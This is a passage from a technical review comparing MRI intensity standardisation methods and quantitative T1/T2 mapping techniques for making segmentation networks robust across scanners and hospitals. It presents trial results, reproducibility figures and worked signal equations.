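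One of the methods, IAMLAB, was the team's own. It filters noise, corrects the bias field and aligns the main histogram peak. The last row of the table shows a majority vote of all five networks.

| Input | Dice, challenge scans | Dice, new studies | Dice, new studies, under 10 mL of lesions | Lesion F1, new studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed brightness | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Landmark method | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
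| WhiteStripe | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Z-score | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| IAMLAB | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Vote of five | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Three of the four methods improved the Dice score by 0.02 to 0.04 on new studies and by 0.03 on the challenge scans. The score dropped from the challenge scans to the new studies by 0.15 with unprocessed images, 0.16 with z-score or WhiteStripe and 0.14 with IAMLAB. Standardisation therefore made the network slightly better overall but not much less sensitive to the change of hospital.

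The lesion F1 score was higher with unprocessed images than with any single standardisation method. The networks using standardised images marked more false lesions, which barely affect the Dice score if they are small.

The landmark method did worst in patients with under 10 mL of lesions, where its average volume error was 157%, compared with 42% for unprocessed images. In patients with more than 25 mL, both had a Dice score of 0.71. This may be because the histogram was small enough for lesions to reach its 99th percentile in many of the training patients, who had an average of 17.6 mL. In a patient with 5 mL, a landmark at that percentile would fall on healthy tissue, and the method would brighten that tissue towards the level of a lesion. The team did not test this explanation.

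The team trained only one network per input for the new studies, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would remain after retraining. Their significance tests account for variation between patients but not between training runs. If the average Dice score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between two networks would have a standard deviation of about 0.014. WhiteStripe's gain of 0.02 could then easily be due to chance, but the landmark method's loss of 0.06 would be unlikely to be.

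A fair test of the vote would compare it with a vote of five networks trained on unprocessed images, because combining five networks usually helps even when they all receive the same input.

### Brain tumours: little added to z-scores

In a second brain trial, *Negligible effect of brain MRI data preprocessing for tumor segmentation*, Kondrateva, Druzhinina and colleagues (2022) tested whether further preprocessing steps help once every image has been z-scored. They trained nnU-Net on three collections of tumour scans and tested it by cross-validation within each one. The table shows the average Dice score. Each of the last three rows adds one step to the preprocessing in the second row.

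| Preparation | 102 glioblastomas | 180 glioblastomas, Moscow | 38 lower-grade gliomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original voxel sizes | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| 1 mm voxels | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| N4 added | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Landmark method added | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Skull removal added | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Neither N4 nor the landmark method significantly raised the score, and N4 significantly lowered it in the first collection. Resampling to a common voxel size had a far larger effect in the two larger collections, as it did for the UK Biobank heart network. With UNETR, a transformer network, N4 raised the score in the Moscow collection from 0.67 to 0.72, but nnU-Net scored 0.74 there without N4.

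Kondrateva and colleagues suggest that these corrections remove useful variation along with unwanted variation. But the test patients came from the same mixture of scanners as the training patients, with at least 28 protocols in the first collection and 51 in the second. The training data therefore already included most of the variation that standardisation is meant to remove. The team also transferred networks between collections, but fine-tuned them on the new collection before testing, so none of the results show how standardisation performs at a hospital whose scans were not used in training.

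### Repeated training on knee scans

Of these trials, the one on knee MRI best measures variation between training runs. Mills, Conaghan and Relton (2026) compared seven intensity normalisation methods in *A Systematic Benchmark of Intensity Normalisation Methods for 3D Knee MRI Segmentation*. For each method, they trained five nnU-Nets on different portions of the same data to outline the menisci, the pads of cartilage in the knee. They tested all 35 networks on held-out scans from the same collection and on scans from 155 Stanford patients.

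The methods included two forms of min-max scaling, which rescales each image's intensities to run from 0 to 1. The robust form first clips the darkest and brightest 1% of voxels. Histogram equalisation spreads the values evenly over the scale, and CLAHE does this in small regions and limits how far it can raise contrast. The peak-based method resembles WhiteStripe but uses a peak in the knee's histogram. The table gives Dice scores as percentages because the differences are small.

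| Method | Same collection | Stanford | Standard deviation between networks, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 88.93 | 79.10 | 0.34 |
| Z-score | 89.04 | 78.95 | 0.28 |
| CLAHE | 88.83 | 78.86 | 0.26 |
| Robust min-max | 88.90 | 78.48 | 0.26 |
| Min-max | 89.05 | 78.45 | 0.23 |
| Peak-based | 89.05 | 78.44 | 0.14 |
| Histogram equalisation | 88.68 | 78.31 | 0.24 |

The landmark method beat z-score scaling by 0.15 points, about half the standard deviation among networks trained the same way. The 0.5-point gap between z-score and min-max scaling is about twice that standard deviation, so it is more likely to be real. The best and worst methods differed by 0.8 points, while every method lost about 10 points between the two collections. The choice of method explained 0.5% of the variation in Dice scores at Stanford.

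The landmark method made the histograms of the two collections look much more alike than z-score scaling did, but did not significantly improve the Dice score. Most of the 10-point loss must therefore have another cause. The collections also differed in TE, TR, patients and the people who drew the outlines. However, z-score scaling led the networks to underestimate meniscus volume by about 2%, while the landmark method had almost no such bias.

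The peak-based method tied for first place on the original collection and came second to last at Stanford. Mills and colleagues think it misestimated the peaks in the unfamiliar histograms. All seven methods rescale the image in some way, so the trial doesn't show what would happen without scaling.

### One prostate trial at two sites

Evidence for the prostate is more limited. In *Generalizable Multi-Site Training and Testing of Deep Neural Networks Using Image Normalization*, Onofrey, Casetti-Dinescu and colleagues (2019) tested five methods on 600 prostate segmentations from two sites. They found that networks trained at one site did not fully generalise to the other, so developers need to test both within and between sites. The networks outlined the whole gland, a task that tends to transfer between scanners more easily than cancer detection, so the result gives little indication of whether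 standardisation would help a model find tumours.

### Standardised inputs or augmented training

The evidence for standardising intensity is strongest when it is compared with no scaling at all. Reinhold and colleagues trained networks to turn T1-weighted brain scans into T2-weighted or FLAIR images, using nine healthy people for training and nine for testing, all scanned with the same sequence on the same scanner. Without scaling, the neural network needed 400 rounds of training instead of 100, and its T2-weighted images had an average correlation of zero with the real ones. In the failed cases, grey matter in the test scan was about as bright as white matter in most of the training scans. All seven scaling methods improved on this, and none was consistently better than the others.

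Standardisation is also easy to inspect. By plotting the histogram before and after, a user can see if, for example, white matter has landed at 45 instead of 75, and stop before running the model. If a model was trained on standardised images, a new hospital can use it without labelled scans or retraining. But the hospital has to apply exactly the same method as the developer, because using the landmark method with a model trained on z-scores would give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on.

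The opposing argument is that modern training makes the choice of standardisation method almost irrelevant. Augmentation randomly changes the training images, and nnU-Net varies their brightness, contrast and noise by default. A network trained this way learns not to depend on exact brightness values, so standardisation has less to add. The knee results fit this argument. Standardisation also cannot restore contrast that the scan never captured. Kushol and colleagues standardised their scans, but their networks still lost accuracy on scans from other manufacturers.

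The two positions are compatible if some scaling is essential but the choice among sensible methods matters little. The brain trials neither confirm nor rule this out. Ghazvanchahi and colleagues used only mild geometric augmentation, such as rotation, and found larger differences between methods than Mills and colleagues did. This would be expected if brightness augmentation can replace standardisation, but the two studies also differed in organ, network and range of methods. Kondrateva and colleagues used no augmentation and still saw no gain from standardisation, though they tested on familiar scanners.

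To settle the question, a team would need to vary both standardisation and augmentation in one experiment. It would train the same network on unprocessed, z-scored and landmark-matched images, each with and without random brightness changes, and test all six versions at unseen sites. If augmentation replaces standardisation, the three types of image should give different results only when the network is trained without augmentation. If the team trained five networks per version and results varied as much as in the knee trial, the difference between two versions would have a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, small enough to detect a gain of half a point.

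The test set should ideally consist of paired scans. It should also include patients with very small and very large lesions, and the two groups should be scored separately. An average over a typical group would understate harm like that caused by the landmark method in patients with few lesions.

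## Trials of quantitative mapping

Quantitative mapping measures a physical property of tissue, such as T1 or T2, whereas intensity standardisation adjusts image brightness after the scan. Mapping helps a model only if different scanners measure the same value in the same tissue.

### From several images to milliseconds

To make a map, the scanner takes several images of the same anatomy with one setting changed. Software then fits the signal equation to the values at each point and stores the result. For T2, two spin-echo images with different echo times are enough, because dividing one signal by the other cancels everything except T2 decay:

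T2 = (TE2 − TE1) / ln(S1/S2)

Suppose a voxel has a brightness of 800 at a TE of 20 ms and 439 at 80 ms. ln(800/439) is 0.60, so T2 is the 60 ms difference in TE divided by 0.60, or 100 ms. A coil twice as sensitive would record 1,600 and 878, and T2 would still be 100 ms. The scale factor that software applies before saving also cancels, but only if it is the same for both images. If the second image came out 10% too bright, the measured T2 would be 119 ms. This problem occurs in practice. Boudreau, Karakuzu and colleagues had to convert some Philips files again because an export option had changed the scaling (*Results of the ISMRM 2020 joint Reproducible Research & Quantitative MR study*).

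Noise does not cancel either. Noise equal to 2% of the first signal causes an error of about 7% in the T2 in this example. In fluid with a T2 of 2,000 ms, the two signals would differ by only 3%, so the same noise would make the result almost meaningless. Acquiring more echoes, and later ones, reduces the error but makes the scan longer.

The reference method for T1 is inversion recovery, which repeats the scan with several inversion times (TI) and fits:

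S(TI) = a + b · exp(−TI/T1)

The constants a and b include the effects of coil gain, proton density, TR and flip angle. A faster method, variable flip angle, compares gradient echo images taken at different flip angles. The measured T1 scales roughly with the square of the true flip angle, so an angle 10% smaller than intended makes T1 about 19% too short. The map is therefore still affected by unevenness in the transmitted radio field, though not by the bias field of the receiver coils.

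Even a perfect T1 map changes with field strength, because T1 itself does. *Repeatability and reproducibility of rapid T1 mapping of brain tissues* gives 290 ms for white matter and 332 ms for the cortex at 64 mT. At 3T, Boudreau and colleagues' averages were 828 ms for the genu (white matter that connects the two halves of the brain) and 1,548 ms for the cortex. T1 at 3T is therefore 2.9 times as long in white matter and 4.7 times as long in the cortex, so no single factor can convert one map into the other. If a model were trained only on 3T maps, the cortex at 64 mT would have a shorter T1 than any brain tissue in its training data.

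### Eighteen groups and one T1 recipe

In 2020, two study groups of the International Society for Magnetic Resonance in Medicine (ISMRM) asked researchers to set up the same published inversion recovery protocol on their own scanners. It specified four inversion times, from 50 to 2,500 ms. *Repeat it without me* (2024), the final report, covers 18 submissions with 39 phantom and 56 human datasets from three manufacturers' scanners. All but one submission used 3T. The phantom contains spheres of liquid with known T1 values. The table gives the coefficient of variation of T1.

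| Measured in | Between submissions | Within one submission |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| Genu | 5.9% | 3.2% |
| Cortex | 16% | 6.9% |

The 2.9% figure comes from one group that scanned a single phantom on seven scanners of the same make with identical settings, so it measures how much scanners differ when one team controls the protocol. The figures from human scans also include differences between people. One researcher placed small regions of interest in the brain by hand, on slices that did not always cover the same anatomy, which probably explains part of the 16% figure for the cortex.

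Two submissions account for much of the variation in the phantom. Many scanners save only the size of the signal, so the fitting software has to estimate which points after the inversion pulse were negative. In one sphere, the signal at the second inversion time was close to zero, and the software probably assigned it the wrong sign for these two submissions. Boudreau and colleagues found that removing the two submissions lowered the variation in that sphere from 12.8% to 4.2%, and the average over five spheres from 6.1% to 4.1%. The measurements they compared in detail did not cluster by manufacturer.

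The preprint described the reproducibility as good, while the final report concluded that the original paper did not give enough detail to reproduce the protocol. Both conclusions are reasonable, depending on how the T1 measurements are used. T1 is 87% longer in the cortex than in the genu, so a 6% error would rarely cause a segmentation network to mislabel one as the other. A diagnosis based on a change of a few per cent would be much less reliable.

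### Vendor-neutral sequences

Faster methods of measuring T1 vary more between scanners. Boudreau and colleagues cite a phantom study by Bane and others at eight centres, in which the variation between 3T scanners was 5.5% for inversion recovery and 22.9% for the faster variable flip angle method. *Multi-site, multi-platform comparison of MRI T1 measurement using the system phantom* tested both methods on nine 1.5T scanners and eighteen 3T scanners. Variable flip angle measurements were much further from the reference values than inversion recovery measurements, which stayed close to them.

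Manufacturers program the same method differently. A vendor-neutral sequence removes that source of variation by having scanners of several makes run the same file of radio pulses and gradients. *Vendor-neutral sequences and fully transparent workflows improve inter-vendor reproducibility of quantitative MRI*, by Karakuzu, Biswas and colleagues, compared such a sequence with the manufacturers' own on three scanners from two vendors. In a phantom, T1 differences between vendors fell from 8–19.4% to 0.2–5%, and errors against the true T1 fell from 7–11% to 0.2–4%. Differences between vendors also fell significantly in the brains of three volunteers.

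A second test had a similar result, mostly for T2. *Vendor-agnostic 3D multiparametric relaxometry improves cross-platform reproducibility* scanned a phantom and three people on four 3T scanners from two vendors. In the phantom, the variation of T2 was 17% with the manufacturers' methods and 2.3% with the shared one. For T1, it was 4.9% and 3.4%.

*An Open-Source, Reproducible MRI Data Acquisition and Reconstruction Workflow Using Pulseq* ran ordinary brain sequences from shared files on nine scanners from four vendors. The images agreed well with those from the manufacturers' own sequences, but some differences remained. A hospital that switched to the shared sequences could therefore introduce a scanner shift for a model trained on the manufacturer's images.

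Calibration with a phantom is an alternative that keeps the manufacturer's sequence. In *Development of a standardized MRI protocol for pancreas assessment in humans*, five centres measured a vial with a T1 of 500 ms and got values from 447 to 500 ms. One centre had the lowest value for every vial, and a correction can remove this kind of consistent error. *Repeatability and reproducibility of multiparametric magnetic resonance imaging of the liver* applied such a correction to 90 phantom scans and reduced the variation in T1 from 1.5% to 0.77% at 1.5T and from 2.9% to 1.1% at 3T. The correction may need updating, because *T1 mapping performance and measurement repeatability*, a study of heart mapping, found that some combinations of scanner and sequence varied by more than 1–2% over one to two years.

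In people, agreement between sites is best for heart measurements. In *Multi-site comparison of parametric T1 and T2 mapping*, volunteers travelled between three sites, and their average T1 was 1,207, 1,207 and 1,219 ms. The largest difference, 12 ms, is less than half the standard deviation among the volunteers at any site.

### MR fingerprinting

MR fingerprinting measures T1 and T2 together. The scanner varies the flip angle and TR from pulse to pulse, so the signal from each tissue rises and falls in its own pattern. Software simulates the pattern for many combinations of T1 and T2 and assigns each voxel the combination whose pattern best fits the measured signal.

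In *OpenMRF*, Griesler, Stebani and colleagues (2026) ran fingerprinting from shared files on seven Siemens scanners, one GE and one United Imaging. One of their sequences uses 1,000 pulses after an inversion. Its simulated library covers T1 from 10 ms to 4 seconds and T2 from 1 ms to 3 seconds in steps of 2.5%, giving roughly 50,000 combinations. At 3T the software also had to estimate the strength of the transmitted field, which can differ from its intended value by 30%. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the error in the phantom.

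| Field strength | Sites | T1 error | T2 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55T | 1 | 2.8 ± 2.4% | −0.4 ± 8.4% |
| 1.5T | 3 | −1.3 ± 1.9% | −1.7 ± 6.7% |
| 3T | 4 | 0.1 ± 3.1% | −1.6 ± 10.0% |

The average errors are small, but individual T2 values can easily be 10% off at 3T. T2 varied by only 1.6% over five scans at that field strength, so poor repeatability is not the reason. Each standard deviation combines variation across vials, sequences and scanners, so it does not show how much comes from the scanner. The sites also used different phantoms, and the team draws no conclusion about vendors because there was only one machine each from GE and United Imaging.

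T2 errors can be much larger. *Reproducibility of magnetic resonance fingerprinting-based T1 mapping of the healthy prostate* reports an average phantom T2 of 471 ms with fingerprinting at 1.5T, compared with 138 ms with a spin-echo method. At 3T the two methods nearly agreed, at 96 and 93 ms. These are averages over many vials, so a few vials with a very long T2 could have caused most of the gap at 1.5T.

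Repeat scans of the same person on one machine agree closely. In *Acceleration of 2D-MR fingerprinting by reducing the number of echoes*, which scanned 28 people, coefficients of variation across brain regions were 0.4–1.6% for T1 and 0.6–3.1% for T2. *Mapping Neurodegenerative Changes in Clinically Uncertain Parkinsonian Syndrome Patients* reports similar figures for MR-STAT, another fast method that maps both T1 and T2.

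Methods that give repeatable results can still differ from each other, as these values for healthy brain tissue at 3T show. The last row repeats Stanisz and colleagues' measurements on animal tissue.

| Method | White matter T1 / T2 (ms) | Grey matter T1 / T2 (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion recovery, challenge | 828 / – | 1,548 / – |
| Fingerprinting, Griesler and colleagues | 939 / 43 | 1,363 / 59 |
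| MR-STAT, Parkinsonian study | 1,016 / 42 | 1,447 / 59 |
| Tissue samples | 1,084 / 69 | 1,820 / 99 |

Differences in the people and regions measured are unlikely to explain why T2 was about 40% shorter with the two fast methods than in the samples. Griesler and colleagues suspect that their method underestimates T2 at 3T. Even one method can give different values. The earlier MR-STAT study of 49 people found an average white-matter T1 of only 658 ms. *Comparison of R1 Mapping Protocols* (2019) advises comparing values across protocols "tentatively, if at all". The same caution applies to ADC. A model trained on maps from one method may therefore fail on maps from another, even at the same field strength.

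### Models trained on maps and on simulated images

Ni, Liu and Li provide the most direct comparison of maps with ordinary images. They report that their network, which uses fingerprinting maps as input, transferred between manufacturers better than approaches based on ordinary images. But the network generates other types of MRI image, so the result may not carry over to segmentation or diagnosis.

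More teams use maps to make training images. *Acquisition-invariant brain MRI segmentation with informative uncertainties* (Borges, Shaw and colleagues, 2021) extends the earlier simulations, which used maps of 27 people and also gave the network the scan settings. At each training step, the software now simulates several images of one person with random scan settings. Because the anatomy is identical in these images, the team also penalises the network when its internal features differ between them.

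They tested the networks on simulated images with settings inside and outside the training range. For example, the wider test extended the range of MP-RAGE inversion times from 600–1,200 ms to 100–2,000 ms. The table shows results for grey matter. Volume variation is the coefficient of variation across images of the same person.

| Sequence and network | Dice, inside / outside | Volume variation, inside / outside |
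|---|---|---|
| MP-RAGE, ordinary nnU-Net | 0.966 / 0.956 | 0.6% / 2.3% |
| MP-RAGE, full method | 0.971 / 0.971 | 0.04% / 0.5% |
| Spoiled gradient echo, ordinary nnU-Net | 0.878 / 0.872 | 6.2% / 17.0% |
| Spoiled gradient echo, full method | 0.930 / 0.913 | 1.6% / 2.9% |

In the third row, the Dice score hardly falls, but the volumes become almost three times as variable. The penalty brought the largest single improvement, and supplying the settings alone was not enough. On spoiled gradient echo images outside the training range, a network with the settings but without the penalty had a white-matter variation of 26.5%, worse than the ordinary network's 15.9%.

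These test images are all simulated, but Borges and colleagues also report that segmentation quality held up on real data from other sites. *PSACNN* (2019) reports a harder test. The team trained a network on images calculated from estimated tissue maps, then applied it to scans of 14 people from a 1.5T GE machine with an unfamiliar sequence. Its average Dice score was 0.764, close to the 0.771 and 0.780 of two established programs. A network trained without the simulated images did worst, even though the team had standardised the white matter peak.

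Chalcroft, Crinion and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of simulated training data for stroke models. One used maps that a network had estimated from MP-RAGE scans, and the other used maps generated from tissue labels. Models trained on either kind outperformed an ordinary nnU-Net on several unseen datasets.

### Estimating maps that nobody acquired

Hospital archives contain very few T1 and T2 maps, but a network can estimate them from ordinary scans. *Quantitative mapping from conventional MRI using self-supervised physics-guided deep learning* (2026) estimates them from T1-weighted, T2-weighted and FLAIR images of patients with a wide range of diseases. Average T1, T2 and proton density varied by about 1% or less between four Philips scanner models, and by a similar amount between nine groups of protocols.

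That is less variation than the challenge found between groups that measured T1 directly, but it doesn't show that the estimates are more accurate. Averaging over many patients hides individual errors, and all the scanners were from one manufacturer. Three images give three equations per voxel for three unknowns (T1, T2 and proton density), but each image also has its own unknown scale. The network needs other information to set those scales, and if it relies on typical tissue values, its averages will look consistent on any scanner. The maps did show the patients' lesions, so the network was not simply reproducing a standard brain.

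*A Physics-Driven Neural Network with Parameter Embedding for Generating Quantitative MR Maps* (2025) trained another network on scans of healthy infants, then applied it to scans from a different vendor. There were no measured maps to check the results against. The estimated proton density of fluid was 2.3 times that of white matter, whereas the values used earlier in the signal equation give a ratio of 1.3. This suggests that the estimates were far off, even though the maps looked realistic.

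### Scan time, motion and mapping on the scanner

Inversion recovery is too slow for routine use. With the challenge's TR of 2,550 ms and 256 lines per image, scanning a single slice at four inversion times would take about 44 minutes without acceleration. *Generalizable synthetic MRI with physics-informed convolutional networks* (2023) gives 3–5 minutes or less as a clinically practical scan time, and fast methods such as fingerprinting aim for this.

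Movement between images can produce a wrong value that looks normal. If a voxel contains fluid at the 20 ms echo and, after a small head movement, white matter at the 80 ms echo, the formula gives a T2 of about 43 ms, using the 3T values from earlier and a long TR. The true values are 2,000 ms for the fluid and 69 ms for the white matter, but 43 ms looks normal because fingerprinting gives that value for healthy white matter. Movement in the other direction, from white matter to fluid, makes the second signal brighter than the first and gives a negative T2, which software can flag.

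Fingerprinting software took 19 minutes to reconstruct one slice in Griesler and colleagues' study. *Real-time, inline quantitative MRI enabled by scanner-integrated machine learning* (Rot, Dragonu and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of European neuroradiologists in which 39% named time-consuming processes as a major obstacle to quantitative MRI and 23% named missing software.

One research team put a neural network inside the image reconstruction software of a 3T Siemens scanner. The network calculates maps from NODDI, a diffusion model that estimates the density and spread of nerve fibres and the share of free water in each voxel. After a scan of four to six minutes, maps of the whole brain appeared on the scanner's console in under 10 seconds. The conventional fit would take about two hours on a workstation. The scanner exported the maps as DICOM files, so they could go straight to a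 hospital's reporting system.

The demonstration shows that a scanner can run this kind of analysis without extra hardware. The team, which included Siemens staff, tested two healthy volunteers on one machine, so the results don't show whether the maps agree between scanners. The maps measured diffusion, not T1 or T2. The network estimated the free water in white matter at 17–18%, compared with 9–10% for the conventional fit, and it is unclear which is closer because the true value is unknown. Each new diffusion protocol needs a newly trained network, but training takes only about 10 minutes.

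*Reproducibility and quality assurance in MRI* reports that hospitals still do not use quantitative MRI regularly after decades of research, and that user manuals often do not class MRI scanners as measurement devices.
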